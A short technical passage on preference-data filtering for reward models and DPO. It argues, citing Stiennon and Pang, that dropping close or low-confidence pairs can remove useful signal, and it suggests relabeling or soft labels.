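Filters that remove all pairs with a small gap, whichever response the label favors, can remove the only evidence about subtle distinctions, though they do not create false unanimity. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model became less accurate without its low-confidence labels, and Pang and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing difficult pairs lowered DPO's performance on tests of trustworthiness. Before deciding that close pairs contain only noise, a developer could collect more labels on them or give them soft labels.
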